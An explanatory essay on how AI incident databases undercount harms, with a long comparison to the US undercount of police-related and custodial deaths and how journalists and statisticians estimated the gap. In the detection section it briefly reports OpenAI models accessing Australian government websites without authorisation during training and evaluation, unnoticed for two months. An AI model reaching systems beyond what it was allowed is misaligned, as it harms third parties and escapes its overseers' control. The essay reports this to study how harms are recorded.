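# How to count AI harms when official reporting misses many of them

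## How a harm becomes a number, and where cases are lost

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian or a chatbot encouraging a user to self-harm. Exact definitions differ between databases and laws. Several organisations keep public databases of these incidents, drawn mostly from news reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found 9,001 separate incidents in three of them between January 2016 and September 2026. Nobody knows how many more occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the schemes set up by regulators and independent groups and found no standard requirements for monitoring or reporting, so the recorded cases may differ a good deal from the missing ones.

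The United States has had a similar problem counting deaths during arrest. For years the official count relied on voluntary reports from state and local agencies and missed about half of the people police killed. Statisticians and journalists have since studied that gap closely, so it is a useful though imperfect guide to counting AI harms.

### Lists, complete counts and estimates

A list of known cases contains those that reached the people who compiled it. A census counts every case that occurred. An estimate is a figure for the total, including cases that appear on no list, and it depends on assumptions about those cases.

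People often mistake a list for a complete count because both give a total backed by individual cases. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, part of the US Justice Department, designed its Arrest-Related Deaths program as a census. In October 2015, Banks, Couzens and Planty's *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program* compared the program's records of law enforcement homicides with a separate FBI file. These homicides are deaths caused by police weapons or restraint, whether or not the killing was lawful. By the paper's lower estimate, there were 7,427 of them in the eight years studied, and the program had recorded 3,620, so its records were an incomplete list.

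A list's coverage is the share of all real cases that it contains. Here it is 3,620 divided by 7,427, or 49%. Because the total is an estimate, so is the coverage. Banks and colleagues also calculated a higher total, 9,937, by assuming agencies that reported nothing had about as many deaths as those that reported. With that total, coverage drops to 36%.

Coverage describes a whole list, while inclusion probability is the chance that a given case ends up on that list. This chance can vary widely between cases. Suppose that AI systems cause 1,000 harms in a year: 100 car crashes, each with an inclusion probability of 80%, and 900 wrongful refusals of credit, each with an inclusion probability of 5%. A database would then hold about 80 crashes and 45 refusals, or 125 cases in all, which is a coverage of 12.5%. Crashes would make up 64% of the database but only 10% of the harms. Someone who assumed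 the list was complete and representative would underestimate the total by a factor of eight and conclude that crashes are more common than wrongful refusals. Multiplying the counts by eight would correct the total, but crashes would still appear to be more common.

### The six filters

A case's inclusion probability is its chance of passing every filter on the way into a public database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope.

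Detection depends on someone being able to notice the harm, which is easy with a crash but may not be with growing dependence on a companion chatbot. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, points out that dependency, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional problems rarely produce a distinct event that anyone could report. Even a developer can be slow to notice what its own systems have done. In June 2026, models belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. The company discovered this in August, according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026).

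Attribution means recognising the harm as an AI failure. Someone refused a bank loan gets a letter and may never learn that a model scored the application. Police cases show that the cause of a harm can go unrecorded even when the harm is obvious. *Why Did More Than 1,000 People Die After Police Subdued Them* (Dunklin, Foley and colleagues, 2024), an investigation led by the Associated Press, identified 1,036 deaths over ten years that followed police use of force not meant to kill. In hundreds of these cases, medical examiners and coroners did not link the death to the force and instead attributed it to an accident, drug use or an existing health problem.

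Next, somebody has to create a record and keep it. A lawsuit over a fatal crash shows how easily a record can be lost. A Tesla Model S running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, had hit a parked truck, killing one person and injuring another. Tesla told the court that it could not find the data about the crash. FlowingData (2025), drawing on the Washington Post's reporting, recounts that the plaintiffs' lawyers then hired a hacker known for recovering data from damaged Teslas, who worked from a copy of the car's Autopilot unit and found the key data within minutes, marked for deletion. Tesla later admitted in court that it had a copy. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* reports that Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any intent to hide it, arguing that the data helped Tesla's case. Whether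 or not Tesla meant to hide the data, it came to light because the plaintiffs had the money and the motive to look for it, and most people harmed by a product have neither.

A surviving record must still get past the disclosure filter by reaching someone who will report it. Developers and the businesses that deploy AI can collect detailed data about their own systems, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that outsiders cannot analyse what stays in internal files. In the Australian case, OpenAI told the authorities in September, a month after its discovery, through a general email address. Company filings to the US securities regulator give a rough idea of how seldom firms volunteer such news to investors. Of 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to these filings, the companies had themselves reported 33, or 1.7%. They may have announced some of the others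 elsewhere and left them out of the filings because they judged them too small to matter to shareholders.

Capture depends on the database's sources and staff. The AI Incident Database, one of the best known, collects news articles and other documents that contributors submit and editors review. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that each of its incidents had between 1 and 58 reports, and that the most frequent submitters were current or former editors. Capturing an incident that got only one story in a local newspaper therefore depends on whether a fairly small group of people happens to see it. Capture can also come late. For incidents where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and the date a database listed, the listed date was a median of 117 days later, and in a quarter of cases more than 485 days later.

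The last filter is the database's definition of an incident. Two years after its launch, the AI Incident Database had a backlog of reports that pointed to possible harms but did not meet its criteria. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposed a second, looser category, "issues", so that editors would not have to discard these reports.

Real cases do not always pass through the filters in this order. For instance, a journalist who obtains an old record may be the first person to connect the harm with AI. But the sequence is close enough to show how the filters affect the numbers.

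In this invented example, hospitals use an AI tool to summarise patients' notes. The tool sometimes leaves out an allergy, so a patient receives a drug that makes them ill. This happens 1,000 times in a year. The pass rates below are also invented, and each is the share of cases reaching a filter that pass it.

| Filter | What has to happen | Pass rate | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Staff notice that the drug caused the illness | 80% | 800 |
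| Attribution | Someone traces the error to the AI summary | 70% | 560 |
| Recording | The hospital writes up the error and keeps the file | 90% | 504 |
| Disclosure | The file reaches someone who reports it | 60% | 302 |
| Capture | A database picks up the report | 70% | 212 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 90% | 191 |

The inclusion probability is the product of the six rates, about 19%. No filter removes more than 40% of the cases that reach it, and yet four cases in five disappear. (The multiplication does not require the filters to be independent of one another, because each rate already applies only to the survivors of the one before.)

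The same arithmetic can test proposed remedies. If a law made hospitals disclose every error on file, raising the disclosure rate to 100%, the database would hold about 318 cases. If those reports also went straight to the database, so that none failed at capture, it would hold about 454. More than half of all cases would still be missing, mostly because hospitals cannot report errors they never noticed or never traced to the tool.

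### Which harms get through

Halving every pass rate in the table would cut the result 64-fold, from 191 cases to about 3. A similar gap probably separates the most visible AI harms from the least visible, because whatever helps a case pass one filter tends to help it pass the others. Mengesha and colleagues write that the biases "compound multiplicatively".

In their account, a harm is most likely to be recorded if it is sudden, dramatic, new and unmistakably the work of AI, and if the victim is well-resourced, speaks English and complains in public. Their examples are a US chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and draws a statement from the company, and a fatal collision involving an autonomous vehicle that a regulator investigates. Algorithmic bias revealed through a lawsuit has a moderate chance of being recorded. Slow, diffuse harms to people who get little attention from journalists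 have a low chance. Their example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to pursue it, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the system before anyone has identified the pattern.

This ranking is a reasoned judgement. We can't measure the pass rates directly without knowing about the cases that failed, which are the missing ones, but there is some indirect evidence. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in 2024 in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two, both suicides, but estimated that about 2.4 million such conversations took place that year. The estimate is rough because it extends OpenAI's published figures about ChatGPT to every other chatbot, and the great majority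 of those conversations will not have ended in a death. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the database would still have missed nearly all such conversations. An inappropriate reply in a private conversation has almost no chance of entering a database unless it is followed by serious harm that becomes public.

Some people's accounts are also more likely to survive than others'. Every incident in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and the study contains no child's own account.

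### The comparison with arrest-related deaths

An arrest-related death is any death during an arrest or attempted arrest, including suicides, accidents and natural deaths. Such deaths are worth comparing with AI harms mainly because the institution involved often controls the first record in both cases.

On the evening of 25 May 2020, the Minneapolis police issued a press release headed "Man Dies After Medical Incident During Police Interaction". The man was George Floyd, and a jury later convicted the officer Derek Chauvin of murdering him. The release said Floyd had resisted officers and then appeared to suffer "medical distress" in handcuffs, but it did not mention the force Chauvin used. According to Axios' *How Minneapolis police initially described George Floyd's murder* (2021), the department's spokesman had not watched the body-camera footage. He wrote the text from what local sergeants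 told him and from a log of messages between officers and dispatchers, which had no details about force. He denied intending to deceive, and said he realised the statement was wrong only when mobile phone video emerged.

A record like this can be wrong without anyone lying if the first account comes from inside the institution and nobody outside can check it. In more than 100 of the deaths that Dunklin and colleagues examined, police had withheld key details or witnesses disputed the officers' account, and there was no body-camera footage to settle the matter. Independent tallies only partly avoid this problem. According to PBS, the Associated Press required primary documents for each death, typically from government agencies, and did not accept news reports or the allegations in a lawsuit alone.

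AI companies are in a similar position. They hold the conversation logs and vehicle data, and outsiders may depend on them to learn that anything happened. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) set out what the company's own models had done and when the company became aware of it. The police case is also a useful example because statisticians were able to estimate the gap by comparing two partly overlapping lists.

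The comparison starts to weaken at that last step. A death has a name, a date and a place, so two people working from different sources can usually tell whether they have found the same one, but many AI harms have none of these. Allmendinger and colleagues could find a start date for the harm in only 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents. Of the 3,828 incidents that involved malicious use of AI, 1,706 had no company named as the provider or deployer of the system.

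Some harms have no clear boundaries. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm began to affect decisions, or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. An editor could record one incident or one for every family, and no further investigation would show which is correct. When a recommendation system spreads misinformation across a society, there may be no individual victim to identify. Even if every company fully and honestly disclosed harms like these, the total would be undefined until someone decided what to count.

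The two cases also differ in who controls the record. Police officers are present at an arrest-related death, and their department knows that it happened. When a fraudster clones someone's voice to extract money from a relative, the company that made the software may know nothing about it, and the fraudster has the fullest record. Mengesha and colleagues note that attackers don't disclose their attacks and that failed attacks go unreported. The police comparison therefore fits fatal crashes and other accidents involving a company's own system much better than it fits deliberate misuse.

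## How the official count of arrest-related deaths failed

Before 2000 the United States had no consistent national system for counting people who died in the custody of police, jails and prisons. *Why Doesn’t the U.S. Government Know How Many People Die in Custody?*, a feature by the non-profit criminal justice news organisation The Marshall Project, traces the first federal law on the subject to the newspaper reporter Mike Masterson. He wrote a series about these deaths in the 1990s and took copies to Washington to hand out to lawmakers. Congress passed the law, the Death in Custody Reporting Act, in October 2000.

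The Act covered anyone who died during an arrest, on the way to jail or prison, or inside one. Every quarter, states had to send the Justice Department each person's name, gender, race, ethnicity and age, the date, time and place of death, and a short description of what happened. The only incentive to comply was a federal grant that helped pay for prisons, which states could receive only if they promised to follow the reporting rules. According to James's *Death in Custody Reporting Act* (2023), written for the Congressional Research Service, that grant was last funded in the 2001 fiscal year. Collection of data on arrest-related deaths began in 2003, after that funding had ended.

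### Two routes to Washington

The Bureau of Justice Statistics ran the count, which worked well for jails and prisons. The bureau surveyed the 50 state prison systems and about 2,800 local jail authorities directly. Response rates averaged 98% for jails and 100% for state prisons, according to a report by the Department of Justice (2022) on how it had carried out the law.

Reports of arrest-related deaths reached the bureau less directly. The country had nearly 18,000 police agencies, and the bureau relied on a coordinator in each state to report for them. The coordinator had to hear about a death from the local police or find it some other way, then decide whether it met the federal definition, gather the details and send them to the bureau.

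Local agencies reported deaths voluntarily, so the count could miss a death because the agency never reported it. Michael Planty, a former deputy director of the bureau, told The Marshall Project that lawyers for sheriffs and police departments used to call about the bureau's letters and ask, "do we have to?"

Banks and colleagues list seven states that had never taken part in the count by 2009 (Arkansas, Georgia, Maryland, Montana, Nevada, Wisconsin and Wyoming), along with the District of Columbia. Only 36 states reported arrest-related deaths in every year from 2003 to 2011, according to the National Academies' *Data on Deaths and Deaths in Custody* (2025).

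The coordinators who did take part used different sources, including police, medical examiners and news reports. They had no common definitions, and some had more resources than others. The same kind of death could therefore be counted in one state and missed in another. A state might report a low figure because few people had died or because its coordinator had little time to look for deaths.

The same bureau, under the same law, got nearly complete figures when it asked jails directly. Relying on coordinators for arrest-related deaths may explain some of the difference, but deaths in jails are also easier to count. Jail staff know who is in custody, whereas an arrest can happen anywhere, and people may disagree about whether it had begun when the person died. AI incidents are more like arrests in this respect, because they happen wherever people use the systems.

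### Why the bureau suspended the program

In 2009 the bureau's staff began looking for deaths themselves instead of waiting for reports. They used web searches and Google Alerts, and sent what they found to the coordinators to check. From 2003 to 2008 the program had recorded an average of 406 law enforcement homicides a year. It recorded 496 in 2009 and 689 in 2011, the next year with usable data.

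The estimates by Banks and colleagues suggest that the recorded number rose because the searches found deaths that the old method would have missed, not because police were killing more people. The recorded number in 2011 was 70% above its earlier average, but they put the real number that year at about 1,000, not far above their average of 928 for the whole period.

This improvement made the earlier figures look worse. The bureau began reviewing the program in 2013 and suspended it in 2014. After the review found that the program had recorded only about half of police killings, the bureau did not restart it. The bureau had published figures only up to 2009.

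It tested a replacement in 2015 and 2016. Its researchers searched news reports for possible deaths, then asked police agencies, medical examiners and coroners to confirm them and add any others. They also surveyed a sample of places where the search had found nothing. According to James, the pilot identified 424 deaths, 89% of them from the media search. The agencies supplied the other 48, including five from the places where the search had found nothing.

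From this work the bureau estimated that about 1,900 people died during arrests in the year to May 2016. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Justice's Implementation of the Death in Custody* (2018) compares that estimate with the old program's annual counts for 2003 to 2009, which ranged from 627 to 745. The years differ, and the newer figure is an estimate, but the true number is very unlikely to have more than doubled.

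### The 2013 Act and the change of agency

By then Congress had passed a new law. The first Act had expired in 2006, and the bureau had kept collecting data without it. The second is called the Death in Custody Reporting Act of 2013 but became law in December 2014, after several widely reported police killings, including the shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. It asked states for much the same information as before and extended the duty to federal agencies. It also let the Attorney General withhold up to 10% of a large criminal justice grant from any state that failed to report.

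In August 2016 the statistics bureau announced that it would use its new method nationally. But in December the department decided that, because of the penalty, the bureau could no longer collect data on these deaths from the states.

By law, the statistics bureau may use its data only for statistics and research, and must collect them in a way that prevents their use for law enforcement. A government-wide directive also tells statistical agencies to stay separate from their departments' regulatory and enforcement work. The new Act required someone to examine what each state had sent and decide whether to cut its grant. The department concluded that this was enforcement, so it gave the job to the Bureau of Justice Assistance, which administers the grant. Federal agencies face no such penalty, so they still report to the statistics bureau.

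The rule behind this argument has a sensible purpose, since institutions are more likely to answer honestly if nobody can use the answers against them. Earlier in 2016, a task force of police organisations had rejected a proposal to collect data on arrest-related deaths jointly with the FBI, partly because its members feared the department would use the data to "punish" agencies.

The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that the first Act had also tied reporting to a grant, and that the statistics bureau had collected the data anyway. James's suggested answer is that the first Act required only a promise to follow the guidelines, and nobody had to check a state's data to see if it had kept that promise. The second Act lets the department cut a grant if a state "fails to comply", and the department can judge that only from the data. The Marshall Project raises another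 difficulty, which is that the statistics bureau also gathers data under the Prison Rape Elimination Act, which has a substantial compliance element of its own.

James's distinction makes the department's reading defensible, but it doesn't explain why the new collection was so much weaker than the one the statistics bureau had designed. Under the grants bureau's first plan, published in December 2016, the bureau would still have searched the news for deaths and asked states to confirm them. Each state would also have had to explain how it meant to find deaths. The department dropped all this in June 2018, under the Trump administration, saying it would burden states and ask for more than the Act explicitly required. It also decided against contacting local agencies, because the Act referred to reports from states. The watchdog group disputed that reading as well.

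The two decisions came eighteen months apart, and the legal argument supports only the first. In December 2018, before the new collection had begun, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General warned that the plan might not produce reliable data. The plan would make little use of news reports and would rely on state offices that might know less about the deaths than local agencies.

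States began reporting to the grants bureau four years after the date set in the Act, starting with deaths from October to December 2019. The statistics bureau then closed its own collection from jails and prisons, because federal officials did not want states to report the same deaths twice. Jails and prisons had reported directly to the statistics bureau for almost two decades. Now they had to report through a state office, as the police had done in the program that failed.

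The state office was usually the one that distributed federal grants, and in most states it had no power to demand the information. The Project on Government Oversight found that only eight states had laws requiring police, jails and prisons alike to report deaths regularly to state authorities. Michelle Garcia, an official at the grants bureau, told the National Academies that the bureau "did not have the infrastructure in place originally".

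### What the new collection missed

In the last three months of 2019, both bureaus collected data on deaths in state prisons and local jails, so the old and new systems covered the same deaths.

| Deaths reported, October to December 2019 | Statistics bureau | Grants bureau | Grants bureau's figure as a share of the statistics bureau's |
|---|---|---|---|
| State prisons | 945 | 627 | 66% |
| Local jails | 301 | 117 | 39% |
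| Total | 1,246 | 744 | 60% |

(James gives the first total as 1,264, but the prison and jail figures add up to 1,246.)

Six states had not accepted their grants, so they were not legally required to report deaths to the grants bureau. They reported none to it and 169 to the statistics bureau. Eleven other states told the grants bureau that nobody had died in their prisons, but reported 152 prison deaths to the statistics bureau. These two groups account for nearly two-thirds of the gap. The false zeros are more troubling than the missing reports, because readers can at least tell from a blank that data is missing.

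This was the new system's first quarter, and reporting might have improved with practice. *Deaths in Custody*, a September 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined a later period. It compared the records states had submitted for the 2021 fiscal year with government websites and Mapping Police Violence, an independent tally, and found nearly 1,000 deaths that states potentially should have reported but had not. Because the tally relies on public information, the comparison would miss deaths during arrest that states did not report and that never became public, so the true gap may be larger.

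The auditors also found that 70% of the records lacked at least one item that the Act required, such as the person's age or a description of the circumstances. Most of these lacked one or two items, and 4% of all records lacked three or more. Seven of the 47 states that reported any deaths sent no complete records.

Timing explains part of this. The auditors used the data as they stood in mid-November 2021, about six weeks after the fiscal year ended, but official autopsy findings can take up to a year. The statistics bureau had dealt with the same problem by asking jails and prisons for a yearly total and letting them add the details of each death when they had them. The new system returned to quarterly reports and asked states to fill the gaps later. Autopsy delays don't explain missing ages, however, because age can be recorded without an autopsy.

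In the same month, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Uncounted Deaths in America's Prisons and Jails*. The subcommittee concluded that the department had "failed to properly manage the transition" and contrasted the grants bureau's record with two decades of success at the statistics bureau. That contrast is fair for prisons and jails but misleading for arrest-related deaths, which the statistics bureau had never managed to count properly. Moving the work back would not by itself fix the count of those deaths.

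Planty, Johnson and colleagues (2024) assessed the new data more favourably in *Understanding and Reducing Deaths in Custody*, a report for the Justice Department. They found that the arrest-related deaths in the data rose from 877 in 2020 to 1,029 in 2023. They judged the totals "fairly consistent with other data sources", partly because the number of arrest-related deaths was close to the number of police shootings in the Washington Post's database.

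If the official total is about equal to the Post's, it is probably too low, because the Post counted only people whom police shot dead, while the official data should also include suicides, accidents, natural deaths and deaths from other kinds of force. Fatal Encounters, an independent tally with a much wider scope, had about twice as many deaths as the official data. Some of those deaths may fall outside the Act's definition, so the gap doesn't measure the undercount exactly. Two lists with similar totals may also contain different people, and only a check of individual names can show whether they do.

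### The Marshall Project's check of the records

The department accidentally made that check possible through its summary tables. In November 2024 The Marshall Project found that anyone could right-click on a total on the grants bureau's website and download the records behind it. The page changed soon afterwards and this stopped working. The file listed 25,393 deaths reported between October 2019 and September 2023, most with names. The Marshall Project published its analysis in August 2025.

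Its journalists first looked for people who should have been in the file. They had 1,847 names from news reports collected by activists, readers who had lost relatives, and Incarceration Transparency, a project at Loyola University New Orleans that obtains records of deaths behind bars. They searched for each name by hand, allowing for typing errors and nicknames, and then used software to look for similar spellings. They could not find 681, or 37%. One was Joshua McLemore, whose family had won a $7.25 million settlement after he spent three weeks naked in solitary confinement in an Indiana jail and died of dehydration and malnutrition.

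The check established that at least 681 people were missing from the government's count. The Marshall Project warns against applying the 37% figure to all deaths, which would put the true total for those four years at about 40,000, with some 15,000 missing. Its list of names was not a random sample of deaths in custody. Most came from Louisiana, Alabama and South Carolina, the three states that Incarceration Transparency covers, and more than half of the missing people had died in Louisiana. A Louisiana official admitted that local agencies there often fail to report, so the state is a poor guide to those where agencies usually comply. The names also came largely from jails and prisons, which makes the 37% an even poorer guide to deaths during arrest.

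The same names are more useful for comparing the two bureaus. A lawsuit by USA Today had forced the department to release the statistics bureau's records for 2015 to 2019, and the journalists checked these against Incarceration Transparency's lists for the same three states. They found 92% of the names in the older records and 62% in the newer ones. (The Marshall Project's feature article gives the older rate as 96%. Its methodology page, which explains how the journalists did the matching, gives 92%.)

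The pandemic might explain part of the fall, since it began a few months after the new system did and strained prisons and jails everywhere. But it cannot explain the gap at the end of 2019, when both bureaus were counting the same deaths. Together, the two comparisons are good evidence that the change of system caused some deaths to go uncounted.

The file contained almost no information about many of the people in it. Under the grants bureau's own guide, each entry should describe who was involved and how, when and where the person died, so "overdose" alone is not enough. For deaths from police force, it should also say why officers approached the person and whether the person was armed or resisting. Two journalists read 1,023 randomly chosen entries, and both judged that 786, or 77%, fell short. They disagreed about another 78, which they did not count as failures. Including those would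 raise the share to 84%. Because the sample was random, the result applies to the whole file.

About 4,000 descriptions contained only "unknown", "unavailable" or "N/A", and 25 contained only an asterisk. In Virginia, 76 of the 110 people in the file were listed under the name "Decedent". In Harris County, Texas, nearly two-thirds of the entries contained little more than "pending autopsy results", even for deaths several years old.

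Years after Derek Chauvin was convicted of killing George Floyd, the official record still attributed the death to a civilian. Someone had filed it as "homicide", a category that the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *State Reported Deaths in Custody Interactive Tables* reserves for killings by people other than officers. It belonged under "use of force by a law enforcement or corrections officer".

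This may have been an honest mistake. Medical examiners use "homicide" for any death that another person causes, and the statistics bureau's old program had called police killings "law enforcement homicides". Whoever copied the word from a death certificate would have put Floyd in the wrong category. Planty and colleagues found that 5% to 7% of arrest-related deaths each year, or about 50 to 60 people, carried this label, and could not tell what kind of case it was supposed to describe. Police may have killed many of these people. One arrest-related death was recorded as an "execution".

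### The count in 2026

The department had begun to repair the system before the Marshall Project's analysis appeared. In December 2023 it issued guidelines for judging whether states were complying, which satisfied GAO. It now also requires each state to submit a plan for finding deaths. The grants bureau has resumed comparing states' reports with outside sources, as its abandoned 2016 plan had proposed. As far as published accounts show, no state has yet lost grant money for failing to report.

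The results are still not official statistics, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance, which publishes them. Its page was last updated in December 2025 and covers deaths through the 2024 fiscal year. The bureau does not vouch for the data's accuracy or completeness, and it discourages readers from using the data to compare states or follow trends. In *This is How People Are Dying in America's Prisons and Jails*, Mahajan (2025) tried to determine the causes of more than 21,000 prison and jail deaths from the leaked records, and about 60% of the records contained enough information to do so.

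The laws have been slower to change. The Office of Justice Programs' *Taking Action to Reduce Deaths in Custody* describes a short amendment, proposed by the Justice Department, that would let the statistics bureau collect state and local deaths again, but Congress had not taken it up. At the state level, a bill in Delaware's 2025–2026 session, summarised by LegiPlex, proposed to make police agencies report deaths in custody to a state statistics office or risk losing certain federal funds.

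The statistics bureau still counts deaths involving federal officers. In October 2026 it released its seventh set of figures, for the 2024 fiscal year, according to *Justice Department Releases Federal Deaths in Custody and During Arrest Statistics* (2026). But federal officers are a small part of American policing. Their agencies reported 120 arrest-related deaths in the 2022 fiscal year. States reported more than 1,000 to the grants bureau for 2023, but the government does not regard that data as official.

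## How journalists and volunteers counted the missing deaths

In 2012 Brian Burghart, then editor of the *Reno News & Review* in Nevada, learned about the police killing of Gil Collar, a naked and unarmed student, at the University of South Alabama. He wondered whether any central database showed how common such killings were. The FBI collected reports, but police agencies did not have to contribute, so its records were incomplete. Johnson and Christiansen (2020) recount that Burghart then founded Fatal Encounters, the first national database of police killings.

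Three more independent tallies began in 2015. The Guardian ran The Counted for two years, and the Washington Post started a database called Fatal Force. Campaign Zero, which campaigns against police violence, launched Mapping Police Violence, whose records go back to 2013.

### From a news story to a record

Fatal Encounters says it got more of its records from paid researchers and public records requests than from volunteers, though press coverage often described it as crowdsourced. Cox, one of the researchers, describes a project run from Burghart's dining room table, with boxes in the coat room holding replies from 1,916 law enforcement agencies in Texas alone. By July 2020 the database listed more than 28,400 deaths since the start of 2000, according to MSNBC.

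The Guardian combined its own reporting with information from the public. The Washington Post's researchers read local news, police websites and social media, and also monitored Fatal Encounters and a similar list called Killed by Police. The Post required at least two sources for every record and an editor's approval before publication. The researchers recorded the same details for each death, including the person's age and race, any weapon, and whether the person was fleeing.

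Mapping Police Violence's *Data & Methodology* (2024) describes the project's process in more detail. Every morning, software collects news alerts and assigns them to researchers, who decide whether each story concerns a killing by police and then check whether the database already contains it. For a new case, the researcher records who died and where, which agency was involved, whether the person was armed and how the encounter began. A second reviewer later searches for the victim's name, reads the newest coverage and corrects the entry before it goes online. The project aims to publish about two weeks after a death, partly because the first account often comes from the police and may turn out to be wrong.

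With these methods, a death can enter the record even if the police department never reports it to the government. But somebody must still have written about the death or kept a document that outsiders can obtain.

### Which deaths each tally counts

The four projects disagree about which deaths belong on the list.

| Type of death | Fatal Encounters | The Counted | Fatal Force | Mapping Police Violence |
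|---|---|---|---|---|
| An on-duty officer shoots someone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An on-duty officer kills someone with a Taser | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| An off-duty officer shoots someone | Yes | Probably | No | Yes |
| Someone kills themselves during a standoff with police | Yes | No | No | No |

Burghart's *Fatal Encounters Database, United States, 2000-present* has the widest scope. It includes deaths that happened in the presence of police but that police did not cause, and users can filter out those they don't want. Mapping Police Violence needs finer rules because it counts only killings. It counts a driver's death if an officer deliberately rammed the car, but not if the driver crashed during a chase without being hit by police. When someone dies weeks after an officer used force, the project counts the death under the date of the force.

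A government comparison of the lists for June to August 2015 shows how much these rules matter. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Arrest-Related Deaths Program* (2019) found 267 homicides by police in news reports and other open sources. The Counted had 263 of them and the Post had 255. Of the 12 missing from the Post's list, four involved off-duty officers, six involved force other than a gun, and one happened while officers were booking the person into custody. The bureau had too little information to classify the last. So the Post had missed almost nothing that it was trying to count. (The bureau did not give an officer's being off duty as the reason for any gap in The Counted, which is why the table says "probably".)

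This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the bureau consulted both lists while compiling its own. The teams also copied from one another, so a death's appearance on three lists does not mean that three teams found it separately.

Reporters also sometimes misclassified deaths. The Post's list for those months included five deaths that medical examiners or coroners had ruled suicides. In one, the person had exchanged gunfire with police but died from a self-inflicted wound, which may not have been public knowledge when the Post recorded the case.

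### How the tallies exposed the official undercount

The Post's Fatal Force list showed about 1,000 fatal shootings a year, roughly twice the FBI's count, according to Scientific American's *What the Data Say about Police Shootings*. In 2022 the Post tried to find out which departments accounted for the difference. Its reporters used software and manual checks to match each department on the list to its federal identification code, so they could compare each department's fatal shootings on the list with its killings by police in the FBI's homicide file. The Post asked more than 150 agencies to explain missing figures, and only a third replied.

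Some departments with missing figures had reported to their state, but the state's data did not meet federal coding standards, as had been the case in Florida since 1996. The two sources also differ when an officer shoots someone in a neighbouring town. The Post assigns the death to the officer's department, while the FBI assigns it to the town where it happened. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence of a national undercount than of concealment by any particular department.

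Death certificates offer another official count, and it does not depend on police reports. A medical examiner or coroner normally certifies a violent death, and the National Vital Statistics System collects the certificates from every state. *Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980–2019* (2021), published in The Lancet, used the tallies to estimate that this system had missed 17,100 of 30,800 police killings between 1980 and 2018, or 55.5%.

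The researchers treated The Counted as their standard because it covered all kinds of force, had a suitable definition and almost always gave the person's race. It covered only 2015 and 2016, so they also used Fatal Encounters and Mapping Police Violence, which overlapped with the death certificates for more years. They compared The Counted with each of these in the years both covered, and used the result to adjust comparisons from other years. This gave them 5.5 times as much data.

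They used these comparisons to estimate a reporting rate, which is the number of police killings on death certificates divided by the number The Counted would have recorded. They then divided the official count by this rate, which could vary with the state, the person's race and the share of recorded deaths that involved guns. In a simplified example, death certificates show 40 killings in a state where The Counted shows 100, so the reporting rate is 40%. If death certificates showed 20 killings there in an earlier year, the estimate for that year would be 50. Another statistical model smoothed the results over time.

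The researchers assumed that The Counted missed nothing, although a separate estimate in 2017 suggested that it had missed a small share of deaths. If so, the true undercount was slightly higher than 55.5%. A more serious problem is that none of the tallies had usable data from before 2005. For 25 of the 39 years, the researchers had to assume that death certificates missed killings in much the same pattern as they did later. Their margin of uncertainty, 54.8% to 56.2%, looks very narrow given how much the estimate depends on that assumption. The finding that recent death certificates missed about half of police killings is much better supported than the total since 1980.

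According to *The Lancet* (2021), a press release from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which conducted the research, death certificates missed 59% of the estimated killings of Black people, 56% of those of white people and 50% of those of Hispanic people. Anyone relying on the certificates would therefore have slightly underestimated the gap between Black and white Americans.

These deaths had certificates that did not identify them as police killings. The institute notes that many medical examiners and coroners work within police departments, which can discourage them from naming police as the cause. Better instructions on how to describe such deaths might help. An outside list can reveal misclassified deaths, whatever the reason for the error, because it does not depend on the certifier's judgement.

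### The government tries the same method

When the Bureau of Justice Statistics redesigned its own count in 2015, it borrowed the journalists' approach and added a survey. In a letter, the Bureau of Justice Statistics (2015) predicted that the new count would be more accurate than news outlets' lists.

*Arrest-Related Deaths Program Redesign Study, 2015–16* (Banks, Ruddle and colleagues, 2016) describes how the search worked. News alerts flagged articles with words such as "shot", "Taser" or "heart attack" close to words such as "police" or "custody". Software removed duplicates and near-identical articles. The team had already read and labelled about 150,000 articles, which they used to train a program to pick out stories likely to describe an arrest-related death. They gave extra weight to deaths that few articles mentioned, so the program would not learn to find only famous cases.

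In about a year the program sorted more than 2 million articles, and people read the 250,000 or so that looked most promising. On average, they found a possible death in 8% of those. Reviewers then merged articles about the same person and compared the names with the independent tallies.

The survey covered deaths in June, July and August 2015. It went to the agencies involved in those deaths and to 498 police agencies for which the search had found no deaths.

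The two methods found different kinds of death:

| Manner of death | Total found | Found first in open sources | Added by agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 268 | 267 | 1 |
| Suicide | 75 | 62 | 13 |
| Accident | 50 | 27 | 23 |
| Natural causes | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Undetermined or unknown | 25 | 19 | 6 |
| All | 424 | 376 | 48 |

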